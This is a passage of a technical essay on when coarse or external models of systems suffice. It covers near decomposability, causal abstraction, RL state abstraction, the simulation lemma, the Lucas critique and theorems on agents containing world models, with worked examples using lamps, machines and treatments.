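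In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved that a history of readings can sometimes completely replace the missing variables. Roughly, if a deterministic system's states form a smooth shape with $m$ dimensions, then $2m+1$ successive readings of almost any single quantity are enough to identify the full state. For example, one photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is moving, and a second photograph taken a moment later shows the direction. The theorem assumes perfect readings and no randomness in the system, so the record of a breakdown can improve an estimate of which fault the machine has but can't identify the fault with certainty.

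### Parts that barely affect each other

Coarse models would be of little use if most systems resembled the second version of the machine. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why scientists can usually treat a very complex subsystem as elementary, as astronomers do with whole stars. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on social systems, quotes his answer, which concerns what he calls *nearly decomposable* systems. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through their aggregate behaviour.

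Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* recounts his own example of heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of a building. Suppose two rooms each contain two cubicles, separated by a thin partition. Each minute, heat crossing the partition closes 20 per cent of the temperature gap between the two cubicles. The wall between the rooms is well insulated except for a small leak between one cubicle in each room. Each minute, the leak changes the temperature of each of those two cubicles by 0.2 per cent of the difference between them. The cubicles in one room start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in the other at 20 and 10.

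For the first few minutes, a model of either room can ignore the other. After half an hour, the cubicles within each room differ by only about a tenth of a degree, while the room averages are still more than nine degrees apart and will take nearly six hours to halve that gap. From then on, a model with one temperature per room is enough. It slightly overstates the flow of heat between the rooms, because the leak depends on the temperatures of the two cubicles it joins and not on the room averages. The error is only about one per cent, the ratio of the leak's 0.2 per cent to the 20 per cent exchanged within a room.

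*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) described this split mathematically, representing a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) related the accuracy of the approximation to the strongest coupling between the groups and to properties of the groups themselves. Those properties matter because weak coupling between groups isn't enough. If the partitions inside the rooms were as well insulated as the wall between the rooms, the cubicles in each room would not reach a common temperature first, and the room's average would be a poor guide to the temperature of any one cubicle.

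Simon also uses a parable to give a reason to expect hierarchies in nature. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. One assembles stable units of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If there is a one per cent chance of an interruption each time either adds a part, the second takes about four thousand times as long per watch. The parable supports the existence of stable sub-assemblies, but showing that they interact weakly once in place requires a further argument. Simon also points out that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over great distances, so grouping parts by location can separate parts that interact strongly and produce a poor model.

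### Coarse levels that run on their own

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, set out exact conditions under which a coarse level can be predicted without information about the levels below it. They compare such a level to a program that computes $c=a+b$, where the result depends on the values of $a$ and $b$ and not on the state of individual electrons in the computer.

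If $X$ is the detailed process and $Z$ the coarse one, *informational closure* requires

$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}})=I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, somebody who knows every detail can predict the coarse future no better than somebody who knows only the coarse past. The machine with hard-to-repair electrical faults fails this test. A mechanic who has seen a jam puts the chance of repair at 0.3, while someone with only the record of breakdowns never has reason to put it above 0.20.

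The second condition, *causal closure*, holds when the coarse past shows exactly those differences in the detailed past that affect the coarse future. Rosas and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to the first, though it sounds stronger. They add that "causal" should be taken literally only if $X$ captures the whole system. Otherwise, the condition concerns prediction and does not guarantee what an intervention would do.

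*Computational closure* compares the smallest exact predictors of the two processes. It holds if each state of the coarse predictor is a group of states of the detailed one. When $Z$ depends only on the present state of $X$, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse can fail. For example, suppose that each day the machine has a 0.044 chance of jamming and a 0.156 chance of an electrical fault, instead of equal chances of each. These are the proportions that a long breakdown settled into before. Now they hold from the first day, so the chance of repair is always about 0.144, and a two-state model is exact for anybody who sees only whether the machine works. The mechanic who looks inside still predicts better, and the two-state model goes wrong if somebody jams the machine on purpose. Mathematicians call this merger *weakly* lumpable because it depends on the starting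 mix of faults. In the first version of the machine, where both faults had a 0.3 chance of repair, the merger was *strongly* lumpable and worked for any mix.

Some coarse models need far less computation than detailed ones and predict the quantity of interest just as well. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, which Rosas and colleagues use as an example, molecules sit in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. To predict how many molecules will be in each chamber, a model needs only how many are there now. With 40 molecules, that means tracking 41 possible counts instead of about a trillion arrangements. Simulations of refugee movements can likewise track the number of people at each place instead of every individual, provided that the odds of leaving depend on the place and not on the person. If some people are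 more reluctant to move than others, those left in a camp after a month will mostly be the reluctant ones, and the number of people there will no longer be enough to predict how many will leave.

A coarse level can be closed and still not help with a given query. A description consisting only of "the machine exists" is perfectly closed, as is one that tracks only random noise in a sensor. Rosas and colleagues also acknowledge that these predictors are difficult to estimate from data on large systems.

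### Predicting only what a decision needs

An agent often does not need to predict everything it will observe, because it only has to choose good actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a *reward* and a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

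*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) ranks ways of merging states by how much each preserves, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the ranking. The strictest kind, like bisimulation, preserves immediate rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups of merged states. The second preserves the value of every action under every policy, and the third preserves these values only under the best policy. The fourth preserves the best action and its value, and the loosest preserves only the best action.

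In their example, an agent moves around a small grid. The state consists of the agent's position (X, Y), a colour and a counter, and the last two each have $d$ possible settings. The agent can advance the colour, for a penalty that is larger at higher settings, or the counter, for a fixed penalty. Neither action helps it reach its goal. The table lists three kinds of abstraction and adds a model that predicts every observation.

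| What the model must preserve | Features it keeps | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every observation | X, Y, colour, counter | Nothing, if the new task depends only on these features |
| The reward of any plan | X, Y, colour | A prize for reaching a certain counter setting |
| The best action and its value | X, Y | A prize for reaching a certain colour |
| The best action only | X | The original task, if the agent plans with the model |

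With $d=100$, the first model distinguishes 10,000 situations at each position, the second 100 and the third only one. The second has to keep the colour because it affects the cost of an action. The third can drop the colour because no sensible agent would take that action.

A model that merges states because they share a best action can lead an agent to plan badly. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, and the best action in both is to open the drawer. The left drawer holds ten coins and the right drawer one. The model gives the merged rooms a single value, so an agent planning in the corridor has no reason to prefer the left. If the right-hand room is slightly closer, the agent will go there. Walsh and colleagues report that planning with any of the four stricter abstractions yields a policy that is also best in the full task, while the loosest can fail in this way.

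To guard against changes of task, they also propose an algorithm that solves a sample of related tasks, finds which features matter in each, and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one. This protects an agent only if the sample is large and the new task resembles the sampled ones. If none of the sampled tasks offers a prize for the counter, the algorithm will discard it, and the agent will be unable to plan for such a prize when one appears.

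### Value equivalence

Merging states is only one way to simplify a model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow a model to predict the wrong next state, as long as this makes no difference to planning. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which calculates one step of planning. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that rates states, it returns

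$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb E\left[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\right],$$

the expected reward now plus the discounted rating of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of rating functions if they give the same result for every combination of the two.

Suppose a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and each room is worth 5. A model that always predicts the red room is value equivalent to the truth. A model that predicts a treasure room worth 10 half the time and an empty room worth 0 otherwise is also value equivalent, although neither room is behind the door. If we add a second rating function that gives 1 to blue rooms and 0 to all others, both models fail because they predict an average rating of 0, while the correct average is 0.5.

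Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. When every policy and function is included, only the true model remains. They also bound the number of dimensions in which equivalent models can vary. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, 180 independent numbers determine the transition probabilities. Matching three independent functions under both actions still leaves up to 140 dimensions. An agent that needs only those three functions can use any of these models, but the models may differ in almost all their other predictions.

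Grimm and colleagues used small tasks, such as moving between four rooms or balancing a pole on a cart, to compare models trained for value equivalence with models trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible. They limited the models' capacity and averaged the results over 30 runs. Planning with value-equivalent models worked better, especially when capacity was tightest, because those models did not have to use it on irrelevant transitions. The experiments tested the models on the task whose rewards had shaped them, so they do not show how well value-equivalent models work when the task changes. The theory gives no reason to expect them to work well, because a new task generally brings new value functions, and a model that was equivalent for the old ones may be wrong for the new ones.

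### From one-step error to lost value

All these criteria require exact agreement, which is rare in practice. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. If a model merges states that are only similar, or its learned probabilities are slightly wrong, we need to know how much a small error at each step worsens long-run results.

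Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them perfectly, but its probabilities for the next state are slightly wrong. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest *total-variation* error at any step, meaning the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong states. Let $V$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V$ the value the model predicts for it. With $P$ and $\hat P$ for the true and modelled probabilities, the error at a state is

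$$V-\hat V=\gamma(P-\hat P)V+\gamma\hat P(V-\hat V).$$

The first term on the right is the cost of one wrong step. No state can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so misplacing a share $\epsilon$ of the probability costs at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The second term is the error carried over from later states. If $\Delta$ is the largest error at any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore $\Delta\le\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

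$$\Delta\le\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible value is 100, and a transition error of 0.001 at each step can change the value by up to $0.99\times0.001/0.0001=9.9$, nearly a tenth of the total. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same error changes it by at most 0.09 out of 10, or less than one per cent. Misjudging every reward by 0.001, by contrast, changes the value by only 0.1 when the maximum is 100, because a reward error affects one step, while a wrong transition can affect every step after it. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) similarly separates "response error", which comes from misjudging what happens in the states the real system reaches, from "state-displacement error", which comes from expecting the system to be in other states.

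This bound is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the worst case because it counts some probability as misplaced more than once. After $t$ steps, the true and predicted distributions still share at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$ of their probability, and only this shared part can go wrong for the first time. For perfectly predicted rewards, their bound becomes

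$$\Delta\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)},$$

which gives about 9.0 instead of 9.9 in the example. The difference is larger for worse models. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the older bound is 495, which is useless when no value can exceed 100, while the new one is about 83.

No general bound can be lower than Lobel and Parr's, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, the real system stays in a state with a reward of 1 at every step, while the model has a chance $\epsilon$ at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. Few real systems are this extreme. The machine with hard-to-repair electrical faults shows how far the bound can be from the actual error. Suppose the machine earns 1 on every working day, and a manager uses the two-state model with its fixed repair chance of 0.16. The true repair chance for a jam is 0.3, so $\epsilon$ is 0.14, and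 even Lobel and Parr's bound allows an error of 93. Solving both models exactly gives a true value of 46.1 when the machine is working, 43.9 when it is jammed and 42.8 when it has an electrical fault. The manager's model gives 46.0 for working and 43.2 for broken, so its error is at most 0.7.

The bound is pessimistic here for two reasons. First, the machine always recovers, so being in the wrong state costs at most a few days' earnings, whereas the bound allows for losing everything from then on. Second, the errors cancel, since the model underestimates the chance of repair for jams and overestimates it for electrical faults, which are more common. The bound is also pessimistic when a model gets irrelevant details wrong. If the machine has a flickering indicator light that affects nothing, a model that always predicts the wrong colour has the largest possible $\epsilon$ but may still give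 every value exactly.

A planner can lose more than these errors suggest because it compares policies, and the model may overrate the policy the planner chooses and underrate the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the resulting loss is at most twice the error bound, which comes to about 18 out of 100 in the example with $\epsilon=0.001$. Errors that cancel under one policy may also fail to cancel under another. Suppose a maintenance scheme leaves breakdowns as frequent as before but makes every one a jam. The machine would then work on 60 per cent of days instead of 44, but the two-state model predicts no change, so a manager who relied on it would pay nothing for the scheme.

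## Interventions that an external model cannot predict

The manager's maintenance scheme changed the machine itself, but many queries are about something less drastic. The push-button lamp, for example, has a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and lights the bulb at 1 and 3. We can ask how the lamp responds to familiar inputs, such as ten ordinary presses, or to inputs that it accepts but nobody has recorded, such as fifty presses a second. We can also ask what happens if someone changes the inside of the lamp, for example by jamming its counter.

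A modeller can check predictions for familiar inputs against held-back records. For unfamiliar inputs, such as the motor on the gearbox's crank, a structural model is often more trustworthy, though it may also omit the part that matters. For example, if the counter needs a tenth of a second to settle after each step, it will miss most presses when they come at fifty a second. A model that lists only the counter's four positions omits this delay, so it will be as wrong as the toggle model. An unfamiliar input can also change the object's internal structure. A voltage surge reaches the lamp through the interface like any other input, but it may melt a contact.

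### Jamming the counter

Suppose somebody jams the counter at 3. The bulb lights at 3, so the lamp stays lit however often anyone presses the button. The four-state model gives this result once we delete the step from 3 to 0. The toggle model has only two states and one input, a press, so it cannot represent a stuck counter. The nearest we can do is set it to "lit", and it then predicts that the next press will turn the light off. We could add a third state, "permanently lit", but only if we already knew what the jam would do.

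A second lamp has a counter with only two positions, 0 and 1, and lights the bulb at 1. Like the four-position lamp, it behaves as a toggle. If one of the contacts that light the bulb breaks, the four-position lamp still lights once in every four presses, because it has a second such contact. The two-position lamp has only one, so it never lights again. No record of presses from before the break could show which of these would happen.

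The general argument has three premises:

1. Records from the interface can narrow down a component's mechanism only to a class of mechanisms that behave identically at the interface.
2. Some members of that class respond differently to a certain internal change.
3. The query asks what happens after that change.

The records alone are therefore not enough to answer the query. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better learning method would help, because the mechanisms in the class fit every possible record equally well.

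### Ways round the argument

People usually have evidence about a mechanism beyond its external behaviour. A repairer can take the lamp apart, or may know that this manufacturer uses only four-position counters. Jaynes could work out the shape of Wolf's dice because he knew how people make dice. *Physically Viable World Models* applies the argument to physical scenes, where objects with different masses, friction or viscosity can look the same until something acts on them. According to the paper, a modeller may still be able to identify the right system with full access to its state, a wide range of interventions, tests designed for the purpose or strong physical assumptions. When the evidence leaves several systems possible, the paper recommends an answer that depends on the unknown quantity, such as one pouring time for water and another for honey.

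The premise that the mechanisms respond differently is also false for some changes. If we reverse the counter to run from 3 down to 0, the light still alternates in both lamps. The external model is right in this case, but we need to know something about the inside to be sure.

When the mechanisms give different predictions, the best action can depend on which mechanism is correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example with two treatments for a disease, A and B. Patients are of five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. Doctors have recorded blood pressure and recovery under both treatments, and now want to treat patients who also take another drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. The table lists the treatments that work for each type under two possible mechanisms.

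| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, mechanism 1 | What works with the drug, mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, and the two mechanisms produce identical records. With the drug, A works for 20 per cent and B for 80 per cent under mechanism 1, but A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent under mechanism 2. A doctor who has only the records cannot tell whether to prescribe A or B to a patient who takes the drug.

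The records still limit the answer. If the drug acts only through blood pressure, it changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already good. B works for both types and A for one of them, so if every patient takes the drug, B must work for 40 to 100 per cent of them and A for 20 to 80 per cent. B could therefore be from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. If nine patients in ten already had good blood pressure, the drug would change much less, and the records might be enough to choose between A and B. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when records of this kind can rule out an action.

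Another way around the argument is to enlarge the interface. Suppose an engineer breaks one contact in each of several hundred lamps, labels each lamp with the contact she broke, and records how it responds to presses. A model trained on these records with the label as an input can predict the effect of a broken contact without representing the counter, because the internal change is now an input that appeared in the training data.

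This works only for kinds of damage in the training set, and only if the lamps are alike inside. A model trained on two-position lamps would give wrong answers for four-position ones. Combinations of faults are also hard to cover, because a device with 20 parts that can each fail has 190 possible pairs of failures and more than a million combinations in all. A structural model can often predict a combination from what each part does. To predict it with an external model, we need either examples of that combination or some reason to think that the effects combine simply.

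Often nobody supplies a label, and the agent has to work out what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats a change in the environment as an unknown intervention on a causal model. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of state and possible change, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. An agent that has pressed the lamp's button twice without effect would consider a jam more probable, but only if someone had already included jams and their effects in the model.

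### A hidden part that grows

Internal changes can also happen without anybody making them. Suppose a component has two internal quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which change at the rates

$$x_1'=-x_1+u,\qquad x_2'=x_2,$$

where $u$ is the input and the only output is $x_1$. With no input, $x_1$ decays towards zero. With a constant input, it settles at the value of that input. In any test through the interface, the component looks stable, and an external model that contains only the first equation predicts every reading exactly.

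Meanwhile $x_2$ grows exponentially. If it starts at 0.001, it is $0.001e^t$ at time $t$, which is only about 0.15 at $t=5$. Suppose the part breaks when $x_2$ reaches 20, at $t=\ln 20{,}000$, or about 9.9. If an engineer ran a thousand tests of five time units each, the predictions would all be correct and the engineer would have no warning of the break. Tests lasting ten units would reveal it, because the broken part would affect the output. A sensor that could detect $x_2$ at 0.01 would also give a warning, at about $t=2.3$. But somebody would still have to change the component itself, because $u$ does not appear in the second equation and so the existing input cannot control $x_2$.

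In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed what input-output data can determine about systems of this type, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the internal quantities and the inputs. He divided such a system into subsystems according to whether the input can influence them (*controllable*) and whether they influence the output (*observable*). Starting from rest, the system's response to inputs depends only on the subsystem that is both. In the example, $x_2$ is neither controllable nor observable until the part breaks, so experiments through the interface before then cannot show whether it is growing, shrinking or present at all.

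Even for the part of a system that is both controllable and observable, the data determine the smallest linear model only up to a change of coordinates. One model of a moving cart might use its position and speed as the two state variables, and another might use their sum and difference. The two models make identical predictions, but a mechanic who wants to predict the effect of changing the brakes has to know which combination of variables is the speed. Kalman's theorem therefore shows that the data provide the model a controller needs for familiar inputs but determine little about the physical parts.

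### When a coarse model survives intervention

Some internal interventions have a counterpart in a coarse model. If somebody turns the lamp's counter to 2 by hand, the light goes out and then alternates as usual. Setting the toggle model to "dark" gives the same prediction. The toggle model is therefore accurate for interventions that set the counter's position, provided the user knows which positions light the bulb. It fails for interventions that change how the counter advances.

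Paul Rubenstein, Sebastian Weichwald and colleagues made this idea precise in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They start with a map $\tau$ from detailed states to coarse ones and a map $\omega$ from detailed interventions to coarse ones. For every intervention $i$ that the modeller wants to consider, they require

$$\tau\left(P^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\right)=P^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}.$$

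On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result, while on the right, we coarsen the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model. Both must give the same probabilities. In the Ehrenfest gas, for example, moving any five molecules to the left chamber and then counting gives the same result as adding five to the left-hand count.

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used total cholesterol in 2004 to show how an intervention on a coarse variable can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol consists mainly of LDL, which on the traditional view increases the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which reduces it. If risk were scored as LDL minus twice HDL (an invented formula), a patient with 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL would have a total of 180 and a score of 30. Raising the total to 200 by adding 20 units of LDL would increase the score to 50, while adding 20 units of HDL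 instead would lower it to −10. Raising total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect, and a model that contains only the total cannot predict both results correctly.

Total cholesterol may still predict heart disease well in a population whose LDL and HDL vary together in a stable way. It may also be adequate for predicting the effects of treatment if every available treatment acts only on LDL. Whether a coarse variable is adequate depends on which interventions the modeller allows. The traditional view that HDL protects against heart disease is in doubt, since several drugs that raise it failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials. Low HDL can help a doctor predict who will fall ill even if raising it does no good. The example holds even if HDL has no effect, because raising total cholesterol would still be harmful if the increase came from LDL but not if it came from HDL.

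In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argued that the condition of Rubenstein and colleagues is too easy to meet. It only requires the two routes to agree under one distribution of background conditions, and the right distribution can hide a mismatch. The two-state model of the broken machine had this problem when it was exact for only one mix of faults. Beckers and Halpern defined stricter versions. One requires agreement under every distribution of background conditions, another derives the coarse interventions from the map between states, and a third requires every intervention on the coarse model to have a counterpart in the detailed model.

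### The Lucas critique

Economists faced the same problem with models fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such models can forecast well under an existing policy and still be wrong about what would happen if a government changed it. The fitted relations depend on how people and firms make decisions, which depends partly on the policy they expect.

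Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation matches what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point by which inflation exceeds expectations. For decades inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and everyone has expected 2 per cent. An economist who plots the two series finds that unemployment equals 6 minus half the inflation rate. The government concludes that 6 per cent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 per cent, so it raises inflation to 6 per cent and keeps it there. Unemployment falls at first, but returns to 5 per cent once people expect 6 per cent inflation. The economist's equation was correct for the old data, but it depended on people expecting 2 per cent inflation, and the policy changed that expectation.

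Inflation reaches people through the interface, so an external model could in principle learn how expectations adjust from a long enough record covering many policies, but governments seldom have such a record. Lucas wanted economists to model the preferences and technology behind people's decisions, hoping these would stay the same when policy changed. However, a lasting policy can change them too. Christopher Sims replied in the 1980s that most policy decisions are ordinary moves within an established pattern. For these, a model fitted to past data may be good enough.

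### What robust agents must have learned

An agent that chooses well after changes inside a system must have some information about how the inside works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. The agent's environment is a causal model, which specifies which variables directly affect which others and with what probabilities. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Before it decides, the agent is told what intervention has taken place, such as fixing a variable at a value, shifting it or carrying out one of several interventions at random.

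They prove that if the agent chooses optimally under every such intervention on every variable, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. Suppose a technician must bring either a jam kit or an electrical kit to a broken machine, and each kit repairs only its own kind of fault. We tell her that with probability $r$ somebody has jammed the machine on purpose, and we vary $r$. If she switches to the jam kit at $r=0.375$, the two faults must be equally likely there, so each has probability 0.5. The machine escapes sabotage with probability 0.625, so we can infer from her choices alone that the probability of an electrical fault without sabotage is $0.5/0.625=0.8$.

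The same method can show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose dust and jams tend to occur together. If dust causes jams, a technician who learns that somebody has cleaned the machine should be less inclined to bring the jam kit. The news should make no difference to the technician if jams produce the dust. The general proof works backwards from the payoff in this way, using the switching points for one variable to calculate the probabilities for the variables behind it.

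When the agent's regret is small but not zero, the method recovers an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such interventions. They recovered causal models from agents' choices in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and measured how the models' errors depended on the regret allowed.

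The theorem is consistent with the argument about interface records. Passive records of dust and jams are not generally enough to determine whether dust causes jams or jams cause dust. A developer who wants an agent to cope with changes to either must therefore supply something more, such as data from interventions or an assumption about the mechanism. The agent needs this causal information to be robust, but training it for robustness does not guarantee that it can obtain the information.

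The assumptions are strong. The agent must do well after interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot see. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the proof excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable has no effect on the average payoff. The decision also cannot affect the variables that determine the payoff, which rules out most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expect this last restriction is not essential, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* cites a later paper that, judging by its title, reaches the same result without it.

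A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, while the agent in the paper it summarises is told about them directly. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that adapting to an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model. The reply is correct, but it applies to few agents, because no agent, however good its model, can adapt to an unannounced change that leaves no trace in what it sees before it acts.

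The post's other objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this does not show that the agent contains a separate part that works as a model, or that it consults one. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables the observer chooses. A person's answers to questions about sodium intake, blood pressure and inflammation would yield one causal model, while their answers about diet, heart risk and life expectancy would yield a coarser one. Neither model need match how the person thinks. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a structural model of its environment, but not how the agent stores that information.

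### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a second theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that faces new goals in an unchanged environment. The agent sees the full state of the environment, which has finitely many states, follows fixed probabilities and never traps the agent in one region. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent follows a fixed rule without randomising, and for every goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. They prove that its choices determine the probability $P$ of each transition between states to within

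$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a lamp has a sticky button that works on 70 per cent of presses. Before pressing it 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that at most $k$ presses will work or that more than $k$ will. A good agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches when $k$ is about 70, and the switching point reveals the probability. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.07. With $n=10{,}001$ it is about 0.007. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at $n=101$ is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about that transition.

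No such result holds for agents that optimise only for the next step. Their choices may reveal which action is more likely to succeed, but do not usefully bound any single probability. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model nevertheless fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the length of the longest goals the agent could handle with a low average failure rate.

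The model that the theorem recovers can still be an external one. Suppose an agent sees only whether the original lamp is lit and can choose to press or wait. If we treat "dark" and "lit" as the states, the lamp meets the theorem's conditions. An agent that can produce any required sequence of light and dark must have learned the toggle, but it doesn't need to know that there is a counter. Richens and colleagues similarly point out that when two variables change together, the transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal but generally do not show which variable affects the other within a single step. They conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

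They acknowledge that the theorem assumes full observation and does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, the failure rate $\delta$ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could choose between the two outcomes by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. The extension to partial observation depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. For example, we could ask the agent to commit to how often the counter will reach 3, even if it sees only the light. The agent then needs to know about the counter to choose well, and it may succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing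 the underlying world.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, examines goals of that sort, in which the agent bets on what it will observe after a series of actions. He assumes only that the agent's regret is low on average, and allows it to randomise. If two histories call for opposite bets, each with high confidence, the agent's memory must distinguish them. The rewired lamp lights only at 3, so the next press lights the bulb from 2 but not from 0. An agent that remembers these two situations as the same will bet the same way in both and be wrong in one. An agent betting on the original lamp does not need this distinction.

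Bets at even odds also don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent makes the same bet whether an outcome has a 60 or a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the probabilities by asking the agent to choose between a bet on the outcome and lotteries with various known odds.

Knowing exactly what each action does may not be enough to tell what would have happened under a different action. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, each of which lights it half the time depending on a hidden coin toss, and somebody presses the left one and sees it light. The right button would have lit it too if both buttons respond to the same side of the coin, but not if they respond to opposite sides. The records are the same in both cases, because nobody can press only the left button and only the right button on the same toss.

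## Joining component models into one world model

The easiest way to model a system with many components, such as a factory or a kitchen, is often to model each component separately and then connect the models. The combined model is correct if every component's external model is correct, replacing a component with an equivalent one would change nothing in any system that could surround it, and the components influence each other only through their declared interfaces.

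Suppose we connect the push-button lamp to a light sensor that presses the button whenever the lamp has been dark for a minute. We then replace the lamp and its four-position counter with a two-state toggle that starts on or off to match the lamp. The sensor receives the same light as before, so it presses the button at the same moments, and the toggle gives the same light as the lamp would have. The same step-by-step argument works for any circuit connected to the lamp only through its button and light, even if the light affects later presses. It fails if there is another link, such as a battery that the lamp and the sensor both drain.

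### Swapping parts of a program

Programming-language theorists have an exact version of the first condition, called *contextual equivalence*. As Pitts explains in *Operationally-Based Theories of Program Equivalence*, two expressions are contextually equivalent if exchanging one for the other in a complete program never affects the result. A *context* $C$ is a program with a gap in it, and $C[M]$ is the program with the expression $M$ in the gap. If $\Downarrow v$ means "runs and gives the result $v$", then $M$ and $N$ are equivalent when

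$$C[M]\Downarrow v \iff C[N]\Downarrow v$$

for every context $C$ and every result $v$. Slides from the University of Cambridge trace the idea in computer science to a 1969 doctoral thesis by Jim Morris.

Another set of University of Cambridge slides gives an example of two pieces of code that each add any number they receive to a running total and return the new total. The first stores the total itself, while the second stores its negative and reverses the sign before returning it. If both totals start at 5 and each piece of code receives 3, the first stores 8 and the second stores −8, but both return 8. No program can distinguish them, because the rest of the program has no access to the stored number.

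The definition depends on what the language allows and on which results count. A language with a command for reading any part of memory would expose the difference between 8 and −8. A fast and a slow sorting routine are equivalent only if running time doesn't count.

There are infinitely many contexts, so nobody can test them all. For a small language without stored variables, Pitts proves that contextual equivalence coincides with a form of bisimulation, so one can prove two expressions equivalent by comparing them directly, without considering the programs that might contain them. The builder of a world model would like to do the same with physical components, but has to find out what the rest of the world can do to a component, whereas a language designer decides what programs can do to an expression.

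### When outputs feed back

Even when each part has a correct formula, connecting them can go wrong. Suppose two parts respond instantly to each other according to

$$y_1=2y_2+1,\qquad y_2=-0.8y_1.$$

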